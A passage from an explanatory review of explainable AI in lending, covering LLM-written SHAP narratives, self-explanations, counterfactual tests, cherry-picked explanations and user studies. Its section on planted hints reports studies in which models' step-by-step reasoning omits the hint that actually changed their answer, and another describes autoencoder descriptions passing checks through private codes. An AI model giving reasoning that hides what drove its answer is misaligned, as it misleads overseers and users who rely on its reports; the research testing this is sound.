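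"Your income of £30,000 counted most against you, as our customers earn £50,000 on average. Your debt of £12,000 was lower than average and worked in your favour. On a modest income, even small repayments can become hard to keep up."

The first two sentences match the averages and the two SHAP values. The third may well be true of borrowers in general, but it matches nothing in the bank's computation, because the formula contains no statement about why income matters.

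The second sentence also seems to contradict the template's advice to the applicant to reduce his debt. Both are correct, because the attribution compares him with the average customer, while the counterfactual compares his current situation with one in which he owes less. If the narrative leaves out the comparison with the average, he has no way to reconcile the two.

Narratives of this kind go back to *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), where over 90% of the lay readers surveyed found SHAP-based narratives convincing. In an image task, using a language model also made writing a narrative from a counterfactual ten times faster. Narratives are attractive mainly because they are readable. For a clinical system, *NEURON* (2026) reports that narratives scored 0.79 on how well they helped people make sense of a prediction, against 0.27 for raw SHAP values.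 The narratives still covered 94% of the total attribution.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) examined how accurately five language models put the numbers they are given into prose. Each model received a description of the data, the person's values alongside the averages for accepted people, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three variables with the largest SHAP values. For one German loan applicant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the requested 48 months was "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 among approved applicants. Both figures were in the prompt, but the model added the word "dramatically".

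All five models copied at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset. Getting the direction of an effect right was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 98.6% of the variables and OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini for 71.2%. Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, which sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In data on employees, for example, one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. In the loan example, the equivalent error would be to write that the debt of £12,000 counted against the applicant.

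Some errors result from the instructions in the prompt. In a third of the cases about students assigned to remedial classes, all three variables given to the language models pointed towards passing, so the decision must have depended on the other variables or on the threshold, a predicted risk of only 10%. Two of the models still generated a reason, writing to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

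Even when a language model describes a prediction accurately, it can only explain the variables it is given. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model and passed its top four variables to a language model. On average, those four accounted for 72% of the total attribution, so the language model didn't receive the other 28%. Past defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen variables because the applicant's loan grade already reflected them. An explanation that doesn't mention defaults can therefore be accurate about the credit model but mislead the applicant about why the application failed.

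Explanations can also overstate what is known about discrimination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told some people hypothetically rejected by a law school that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". The model's prompt specified only that the predictive model had not used these attributes. As Van den Bulck and colleagues note, other variables can act as proxies for gender and race, so both could still have played a role.

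Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks on a finished narrative. It must name only the variables supplied, give the right direction for each one's effect, and include the most important one. One of their own narratives failed all three. It presented an applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture as raising his predicted risk, when all of them had lowered it, and omitted the size of the loan, which had raised it most. They audited only this narrative, written by a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen. They recommend using a template instead when a narrative fails a check.

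To run such checks, software has to turn the prose back into data. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each variable's rank, direction and value, and compares them with the SHAP table. The extraction can introduce errors too. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their extractions by hand, 94 were fully correct.

The checks do not cover sentences like the one about small repayments. *How good is my story?* (2024) calls such sentences assumptions, meaning general knowledge that the SHAP table can neither confirm nor refute. Yet *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) says language models are useful here partly because they add knowledge, such as common financial thresholds, and partly because they can answer follow-up questions. A bank could keep both benefits by marking which sentences describe its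 model and which are background.

### Justifications and reports

An earlier approach trained models on explanations that people had written. In the e-SNLI dataset, which Camburu and colleagues published in 2018, each pair of sentences has a label showing whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and a crowd worker has explained the label in ordinary words. If the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the second is "The man is asleep", a worker might write that people can't play the guitar in their sleep.

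The workers had the two sentences and the label but no information about any model, so a model trained to imitate them learns what a person would say in support of an answer. That is a justification in Miller's sense, rather than a report, which describes how a particular model reached its answer.

Suppose a second bank's model looks only at postcodes and also refuses the applicant. "Your income is low for the sum you want to borrow" could justify both refusals equally well, but it would be false as a report of how the second bank's model reached its decision.

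A justification may be enough for the radiologist, who can check the argument against the X-ray herself, but an applicant who suspects that the bank is discriminating by postcode needs a report, because a good justification would hide any such discrimination.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the possible orders of answer and explanation. Let *x* be the input, *ŷ* the answer and *z* the explanation. A system that answers first works in two steps:

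*ŷ* ~ *p*(*ŷ* | *x*), then *z* ~ *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*)

Here ~ means that the system draws its output from the given probability distribution. The explanation depends on the input and the answer, and the formula has no term for how the first step produced *ŷ*. If a separate model carries out the second step, it can justify the answer but has nothing to report from. In the reverse order, the explanation comes first and feeds into the answer:

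*z* ~ *p*(*z* | *x*), then *ŷ* ~ *p*(*ŷ* | *x*, *z*)

The explanation can now influence the answer, but the second step still has access to *x* and may rely on that alone. A third type of system learns to produce the answer and explanation together. According to Sun, this can make them more consistent with each other, though both can still leave out what mattered.

### Self-explanations

In a self-explanation, a language model explains a decision it made itself. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave language models the details of past loans and asked for the probability of full repayment, followed by a brief explanation. For the applicant here, a model might output a probability of 0.45 and the sentence "The applicant's income is low relative to his debt, which suggests a higher risk of default."

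The income and the debt are in the application, so anyone can check whether the sentence describes them fairly. Nothing in the output shows that 0.45 depended on either of them. The bank could change the income and run the model again, but that would be a new experiment whose result isn't in the sentence. AlMarri and colleagues therefore treat such explanations as unverified rationales, to be compared with SHAP values computed for the same model.

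The explanation takes almost no extra computation because it arrives in the same response as the answer. The SHAP comparison took about 440 calls to the language model for each applicant: 4 random orderings of the variables, times 22 evaluations, times 5 background cases. In a companion study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues gave small models only the name of a variable and asked whether its effect would be positive, neutral or negative. The best model agreed with its own SHAP values on 57% of variables, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers suspect that the answers reflect associations with words such as "profit" and "cash". A bank that used these models for their self-explanations would also have got weak predictions. On loan repayment, the best of them scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

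Asking a model to explain its prediction can also change the prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking for an explanation affects how accurately a model predicts. If so, a bank that normally asks only for a probability, and requests an explanation only in disputed cases, can't assume that the explanation applies to the original decision.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Researchers introduced it to improve performance on problems with several steps. Because the reasoning comes first, it can affect the answer, but Sun warns that it may still be a rationalisation of an answer that other factors determined.

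A language model may have one advantage over an outside writer. As it produces each new word, it can use internal values computed for the earlier text, including the application and the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that, with suitable prompting or training, a model can use such internal information to explain itself in ways that observing its behaviour would not reliably allow.

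The evidence conflicts on whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. Without such training, models often lacked this ability. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict how they would behave if the input changed, but neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that some positive results follow simply from architecture, since a model already works with its own internal representations and another model has to learn to read them.

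This affects whether a bank should ask its lending model for an explanation or train a separate model on a record of the lending model's decisions. Either way, self-explanations carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped other models predict the explaining model's behaviour, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

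### Explaining why a model is unsure

Most explanations give reasons for an answer, but a reviewer may learn more from an explanation of why the model is uncertain. Uncertainty can be measured when a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. One common measure is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. But a low probability doesn't show what caused the uncertainty, so a language model asked to explain it may invent a reason.

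CLUE, a method in Sun's thesis, first computes which pairs of phrases in the input interact most in the model's prediction. It then steers the model to write about where those phrases agree or conflict. Sun developed it for fact-checking, where a claim and the evidence may contradict each other. In a loan file, the conflict might be between a payslip that implies an income of £30,000 and a tax return that shows £36,000. An explanation such as "The payslip and the tax return show different incomes" gives a loan officer a specific discrepancy to check and resolve before she decides.

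## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A bank can give an applicant a clear and sensible reason that has nothing to do with how its model scored him. Testing whether an explanation is true of the model is different from testing whether it helps a person judge if an output is correct. The first test is easiest for a computed counterfactual, because it specifies an input that the bank can run through the model.

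### Running the model on the counterfactual

To test whether an income of £36,000 would have been enough for the applicant who owes £12,000, the bank enters both figures, in thousands of pounds, into its formula, 0.04·income − 0.03·debt − 1.08. The score is 0, which is just enough for approval, so the counterfactual is valid. The method's validity rate is the share of counterfactuals that pass this test across many applicants.

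This check takes so little effort that a bank has little excuse for skipping it. The applicant can't run it himself, though, and has to trust that the bank did. Validity also establishes only what the model does with one altered application. A model that depends heavily on postcode could still approve this applicant at £36,000.

### Near misses and retrained models

A valid counterfactual can still fail an applicant who acts on it. In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of robustness, each addressing a different problem. The applicant may carry out the change imperfectly. Someone with almost the same data may get a very different counterfactual. The bank may update its model. Several models may also fit the bank's data about equally well, so that the explanation depends on which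 one the bank happened to deploy.

Searches for the nearest counterfactual stop at the threshold, so a person who falls slightly short of the suggested change can fail to get a different decision. If the applicant's new salary is £35,900 instead of £36,000, his score is −0.004 and the bank refuses him again.

To test whether a counterfactual still holds when the model changes, the bank can retrain the model several times and count how many of the new versions approve the counterfactual. Suppose one retrained version uses 0.038·income − 0.03·debt − 1.02. It gives the applicant the same score as before, −0.24, and a debt of £4,000 would still have been enough for approval. But an income of £36,000 now scores −0.012, so he would need about £36,320.

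Tan and colleagues explain why this happens so easily. There is often little data in the region between approved and refused customers, so equally good models can draw their boundaries through it in different places. The nearest counterfactual usually lands in that region. They therefore require the counterfactual *x*′ to lie where approved customers are common:

*p*(*x*′ | approved) ≥ τ · *p*_ref

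Here *p*_ref is a reference density and τ sets how strict the requirement is. They estimate the density by training a classifier on the real classes plus an extra class of random noise. If the noise is uniform and the classifier is ideal, its raw score for "approved" minus its raw score for "noise" equals log *p*(*x*′ | approved) plus a constant. Their method searches for a small change to the input that increases this difference.

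A high τ gives answers that more models accept, but these answers are further from the applicant's own data, and sometimes he can't reach any of them. Aiming for a score of 0.05 instead of 0 is a cruder safeguard with the same drawback. The bank would tell him he needs to earn £37,250, which the retrained version also approves, but that is £1,250 more than the original model required.

An explanation that fails a robustness test can still be true of the model that refused a loan applicant. If he wants to contest last month's refusal, only last month's model matters, and the bank needs to have kept a copy of it. For recourse, he needs a counterfactual that will still hold when he reapplies. Retraining the model can show how much the answer varies with the data or the random seed, but not whether the bank will decide to lend less next year.

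### Showing only the convenient counterfactual

"Income of £36,000" and "debt of £4,000" are both valid, so a bank can show whichever suits it and still pass the validity test. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, whose model rejects Alice. He tells her she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so he should have shown her the one about gender.

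Their definition makes this exact. A provider's procedure consists of a set of models *F*, a set of explanation methods 𝒜 and a utility function *u* that ranks the results. For a person *x*, the procedure can produce the explanations

*E*(*x*) = { *A*_*f*(*x*) : *f* ∈ *F*, *A* ∈ 𝒜 }

where *A*_*f*(*x*) is what method *A* returns for model *f*. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first under *u*, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The definition takes the procedure as given. A bank that announces in advance that it shows only changes people can make isn't cherry-picking under this definition, even though its applicants lose the same evidence of discrimination as Alice did.

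An auditor sees only the ranking method that the provider claims to have used, and the provider can decide which method to claim after seeing the candidate counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues give an example with five counterfactuals for a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. If the method favours fewer changes, the top counterfactual is an income of €28,000 and a change of gender. If it uses ordinary distance on rescaled values, the top counterfactual is an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044 for the one that changes gender. Both methods are standard, so a provider could hide the role of gender by claiming to have used the second.

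How much an auditor can detect depends on what the provider discloses. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. They used census data and a model built from many decision trees, and generated counterfactuals with DiCE using ten random seeds. When the provider claimed to pick the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the code could see that it sometimes hadn't. When it claimed to pick the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases were all consistent with the claim. Only after checking 100 cases did the auditor find eight in which a counterfactual with fewer changes existed.

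Detection gets much harder if the auditor doesn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran 100 pairs of trials, with the secret restriction applied to one trial in each pair. In 25 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer variables on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better than those from the unrestricted search. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and removing some variables can keep it from making unnecessary changes. An auditor who looks for unusually poor explanations would therefore miss this provider.

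Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if any model, any method and any ranking are allowed. Any counterfactual could then have come from some combination of model and method, so no general procedure can rule out a better one. Few auditors know this little, which limits the result's practical importance. Hinns and colleagues also describe an asymmetry that matters more in practice. An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding a single better counterfactual, but must check every possible counterfactual to clear the provider.

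The second proposition can help auditors when a provider says that its models belong to a simple family, because some sets of explanations are too complicated to have come from that family. The proof measures complexity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that models in the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the explanations imply that earning over €50,000 turns a refusal into an approval for one gender and an approval into a refusal for the other. No linear model behaves like this, so a lender that claims to use one has misdescribed its procedure. The false description may or may not conceal a selective choice.

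Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify the procedure in advance, with declared seeds, a fixed amount of computation and shared standards for each sector. These measures limit the room for choice but don't remove it, because rerunning a declared procedure shows that it could have produced the explanation, not whether the bank also tried others.

### Counterfactuals that a language model writes about itself

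When a language model makes a decision, anyone can ask it what change to the input would have led to a different decision. This takes no search through possible inputs, but the answer is untested until someone enters the changed input in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the result.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven openly available models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their six datasets covered decisions about people, the sentiment of short texts, the logical relation between two sentences, and school mathematics. In one mathematics problem, someone fills a box with sweets, and the answer is the box's final weight, 16 pounds. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct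 answer 22. When they gave it the revised problem afresh, it answered 26.

The model's prediction contradicted its own counterfactual at very different rates, as the first version of the paper, from February 2025, records:

| Model | Hypothetical decisions about people | Income from census data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 32% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 16% | 47% |
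| Gemma 2 27B | 16% | 0% |

On the mathematics problems, most models produced the intended answer less than 10% of the time. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but the Llama models in the table show the opposite.

On the census data, the validity of Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals rose from 67% to 99% when the earlier exchange was left in the model's context. A loan officer who checks a counterfactual in the same chat could therefore get a reassuring answer that the model would not give for a new application.

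High validity can also be cheap. "With an income of £500,000 you would have been approved" is valid for the loan applicant, but it tells him almost nothing about where the bank draws the line. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this by using datasets small enough to cover completely. Each had two to four variables, and they ran the model on every combination of values, 1,920 in the case of income. They therefore knew the nearest input that would really change each prediction. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is

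*d*(*z*, *z*′) − *d*(*z*, *z*_M)

where *z* is the original input, *z*′ is the model's counterfactual and *z*_M is the nearest valid one. A value of 1 would be the full width of the dataset.

One study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. When the models were asked simply for a counterfactual, the one they gave changed their own income prediction 97% of the time on average. That fell to 36% when they were asked for the smallest sufficient change. In the remaining cases, nearly two-thirds, the model's prediction contradicted its counterfactual.

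The results for o3 show both failures. When it was not asked for a small change, all its counterfactuals were valid, but they overshot by 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, 46% of the time. When it was asked for a small change, its valid counterfactuals overshot by at most 0.02, but only about 40% of its income counterfactuals were valid. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

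Mayne and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the trade-off. It persisted with other distance measures, twenty rewordings of the request and more random sampling. Unstable predictions didn't explain it either. When they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid every time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models never tried to work out how they would respond to the new input, and prompting them to do so had a negligible effect.

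These errors matter more in some settings, such as medicine. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model rates a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and adds that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If the prediction would not have changed even at 110, the explanation is false. If it would already have changed at 133, the explanation is true, but it leads the clinician to greatly overestimate how far the man's blood pressure would have to fall to change the prediction.

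Larger models may be better at writing edits that change their own predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling of a model's size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed its prediction. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but the two studies set different tasks. Replacing a few words can turn a hostile film review into a favourable one. But nobody can list every possible edit to a free text to find the smallest, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure only how much of the original text survived.

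They also found that a prompt can make explanations look more reasonable while making them less valid. When the model first had to identify the words behind its prediction and then change only those, its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the prediction less often.

### Predicting other answers from an explanation

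An explanation such as "Your income is low for the sum you want to borrow" doesn't give a changed input to run through the model, but it leads a reader to expect certain outputs, and those expectations can be tested. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests explanations this way. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

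Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. A counterfactual here is any related question whose answer the reader can confidently predict from the explanation, whether or not the output changes. The measure has two parts, precision and generality. Precision is the share of these questions on which the model answers as the reader expects. For example, a reader told that "all birds can fly" would predict yes when the model is asked whether each of nine flying birds and a penguin can fly. If the model answers no only for the penguin, precision is 0.9. Generality is how varied the questions are, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity to one another. "Eagles have strong wings" is less general than "all birds can fly" because it supports few predictions about other animals.

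Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the models' explanations had low precision. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise, which suggests that training models to give explanations people approve of wouldn't make the explanations more precise.

The same test would show that the bank in the previous section gave a false explanation, because its model looks only at postcodes. An applicant told that his income is too low would expect a much higher income to help. Someone with access to the model could raise the income on a hundred refused applications and would find that all of them were still refused.

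Predictions are harder to score when the output is a paragraph instead of yes or no, because nobody can predict its exact wording. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points. They look for a new input that the explanation applies to, and measure precision as the share of the predicted points that appear in the model's output for that input.

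In the medical example, a patient has had a runny nose and frequent sneezing for over three months. The explanation leads a reader to expect three suggestions: endoscopy or imaging, a bacterial culture, and rinsing the nose with saline. For another patient with the same symptoms, the model recommended antihistamines and saline. Only the saline matched an expected suggestion, so precision was one-third.

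Limpijankit and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The explanations helped readers predict summaries of news articles but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. The researchers think the test suits tasks that rely on a skill, such as picking out the main event, better than tasks that rely on knowledge. The prompts may account for part of the difference, because they asked for general principles in the news task and for details of the case in the medical one. In the larger experiments, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the new inputs and did the scoring, after a check in which it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

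An explanation can score high on precision just by stating the obvious. For example, a reader would expect a news summary to include the key event without being told. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore measures how much the explanation improves a second model's predictions. It also takes the related cases from real data, whereas earlier work invented them. The gains it reports, described in the previous section, are compatible with the low precision that Chen, Zhong and colleagues found, because an explanation can improve predictions and still leave many of them wrong.

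The score also depends on who makes the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model acting as judge. A judge who already knows a lot about lending may predict well from a poor explanation. A model can also behave as predicted because of factors the explanation doesn't mention, as long as those factors are the same in every case tested. If all hundred applicants come from one postcode, the test can't show whether postcode matters.

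### Planting a reason and looking for it

A tester can avoid that problem by deliberately adding an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In a loan file, this might be a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The tester runs the model with and without the note and keeps the cases in which the decision changes. Except where random variation would have changed the decision anyway, the note must have affected it, so a faithful explanation should mention the note.

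Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they gave the models worked examples of multiple-choice questions and reordered the options so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The models' step-by-step reasoning supported the biased answers on other grounds and rarely mentioned the bias.

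Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both did better than the models of 2023, but a reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would still have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases. These percentages are for two models from early 2025 and may not apply to later ones.

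Other tests alter the model's reasoning instead of the question, as in *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026). If a step is changed and the answer stays the same, the answer may not have depended on that step. This helps test whether the causes given in an explanation had any effect. Hint experiments can't establish that, and they can detect an omitted cause only if the tester planted it. A model whose explanations always mention the manager's note might still leave out the influence of postcode.

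### Descriptions of a model's internal activations

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. A newer approach, the natural-language autoencoder, starts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. The autoencoder consists of two trained models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. If the recovered numbers are close to the originals, the description must have contained a lot of information about them. Every description can therefore be scored by how closely the numbers match, without any human labels.

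Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, shows that a description can score well even when most of its details are unsupported. He audited a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its descriptions reconstructed activations at 0.84. He then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured the drop in the score:

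Δ*r*(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*_¬*c*)

Here *z* is the description and *z*_¬*c* is the same description with claim *c* changed. A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. Suppose a description reads "a loan application from a nurse in Leeds". If changing Leeds to Bristol doesn't change the reconstruction, the score provides no evidence for the claim about Leeds.

Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but failed when the content words were masked, so the reconstruction score mostly reflected the general topic. Much of the missing detail wasn't in the activation, so the verbalizer had added it. The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be present, the test recovered it only 28% of the time. Even allowing for that, a high reconstruction score is poor evidence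 for any particular detail.

Dingeto found a second way for false explanations to pass in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, and in all five runs they developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor still relied on, as if "Leeds" had come to mean a high debt. To detect these codes, he swapped in a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

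His remedy is to train the underlying model so that a probe, a simple linear classifier fitted afterwards, can read chosen facts from its activations. The probe can then be used to check the description's claims. On a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters, probes ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The method covers only facts chosen in advance and can't be added to a finished model. The evidence comes from one researcher at the company StackOne, who tested small models, mostly with a single training run per setting.

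The developers of these autoencoders had warned that nothing in the training forces descriptions to be faithful. Dingeto also uses the word in a weaker sense than the one defined earlier, since he checks whether a claim is true of the activation, not whether the claimed fact determined the output. When he altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. A probe could therefore confirm that a lending model's activations contained information about the applicant's debt even if the debt had no effect on the decision to refuse him.

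## Showing counterfactuals to lay people and measuring what they learn

The bank can check that an income of £36,000 would have been enough for approval, but an applicant who reads this may still draw the wrong conclusions about how the bank's model works. Researchers study what people learn from counterfactuals by showing them a model's outputs and then testing them. A review cited in Warren, Keane and Byrne's *Features of Explainability* (2022) found user tests of any kind in only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation.

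### Four measures of understanding

In one test, people predict the model's output for a new case, which measures simulatability. The applicant might predict whether the bank would lend to someone who earns £40,000 and owes £20,000. The right answer is no, because that person scores −0.08.

In another test, people have to name a change that would flip the output. This is closer to recourse, and they have to reason backwards. Someone who knows the bank's formula has to see that the applicant is 0.24 short of approval and that each £1,000 of income adds 0.04, then divide to find that the applicant needs £6,000 more.

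In a learning game, people repeatedly make the same kind of choice, and the researchers measure whether their results improve. The last measure is a rating of how satisfied people are with the explanation, how much they trust the system, or how well they think they understand it.

These measures can disagree, as Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim found in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). They taught 340 people how a model classified either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Each participant saw a weight for each variable, a small decision tree of if-then rules, or a mixture of the two. These explanations approximate the whole model, so they aren't counterfactuals, but the study used the tests described above. Each person made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to flip the model's output by changing one variable.

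People who learned the rules for wine predicted the output correctly 74.8% of the time with the rules in view and 63.9% of the time from memory. They flipped the output in only 26.8% of attempts, compared with 43.6% for people who learned the weights. This is surprising because a rule gives the threshold at which the output should change and a weight doesn't. For mushrooms, the rules led to better predictions than the weights when the explanations were in view (78.7% against 65.6%), but success at flipping did not differ significantly. With only one dataset and one test, either kind of explanation could have appeared better.

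The low scores for flipping were partly due to the explanations themselves. The rules and weights agreed with the model on 90% of the cases shown, but they put the boundary between the two outputs in a slightly different place, so a person could follow a rule exactly and still fail to flip the output. Some people also stopped reasoning backwards. For example, one of the 24 students in a preliminary study reported repeating the last change they had made to a wine's sulphates. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded a further 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, so a typical bank customer might do worse than these figures suggest.

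Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they are also the easiest to misread, because a person can agree with "I understand how this works" without being able to predict anything the system does. A clear sentence may be enough to make them agree. People tend to overestimate how well they understand the causes behind familiar things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. "An income of £36,000 would have been enough" is clear and true, and may leave the applicant feeling that he knows the bank's rule, although the sentence doesn't mention debt. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app for people with diabetes in which this seems to have happened. Participants who saw contrastive rules reported understanding the system better than those who saw no explanation, but they predicted its behaviour no better and tended to follow its advice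 even when it was wrong.

### Counterfactuals compared with no explanation

Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment with 127 people and a fictional app that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The app uses the units of alcohol drunk, the time spent drinking, body weight, gender and whether the driver has a full stomach. Participants guessed the app's output for 40 drivers and learned the right answer after each guess. One group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then guessed the app's output for 40 new drivers without feedback or explanations.

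| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but only by about two more correct answers in every 40, on a task where guessing gets half right. The paper reports this as an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, although its means and standard deviations imply about 0.57. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

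People rated their satisfaction 0.76 standard deviations higher with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and their trust 0.88 higher, even though the two groups predicted about equally well. Neither rating was significantly higher with counterfactuals than with no explanation, although that was the only comparison in which predictions improved. Someone choosing an explanation by its ratings would therefore have learned almost nothing about which one taught people more. The causal explanations may have annoyed people by repeating a number already on the screen, whereas the counterfactuals added a new one.

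Participants improved between the two phases on questions about gender or a full stomach, whichever explanation they had seen, but not on questions about units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters, since the cases included 60 different drinking times and 36 different weights, but only two values each for gender and stomach. This is discouraging for lending, where the important variables are mostly amounts of money.

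Prior knowledge complicates this experiment, because most adults have some idea of how drinking affects people. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) avoided the problem with a game about feeding imaginary aliens. Players choose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model calculates how much the pack grows or shrinks. In the first experiment, more leaves of one plant made the pack grow faster, up to five leaves, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third. Players made 12 choices. After every second choice they saw a summary of what they had done, and half of the players also saw choices that would have worked better.

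The differences were much larger than in the alcohol experiment. By the last round, none of the 19 players without counterfactuals had grown their pack beyond two aliens, the minimum the game allowed. The 20 players with counterfactuals kept improving, and from the ninth round on they were ahead by at least 1.7 standard deviations. They also rated the feedback as more usable.

However, a player can enlarge the pack by copying the suggested leaves without knowing why they work, so the questions after the game are better evidence of understanding. When asked which plants mattered, players with counterfactuals matched the truth 3.0 times on average, against 1.9 for players without them. For plants that didn't matter, the figures were 3.2 and 2.4. Players with counterfactuals had clearly learned something about the rule, though less than one would guess from the size of their packs. The control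 group also had very little to learn from, since they knew only that their aliens were disappearing, whereas people without explanations in the alcohol experiment still saw the right answer for 40 drivers.

### Ranges, formats and controls

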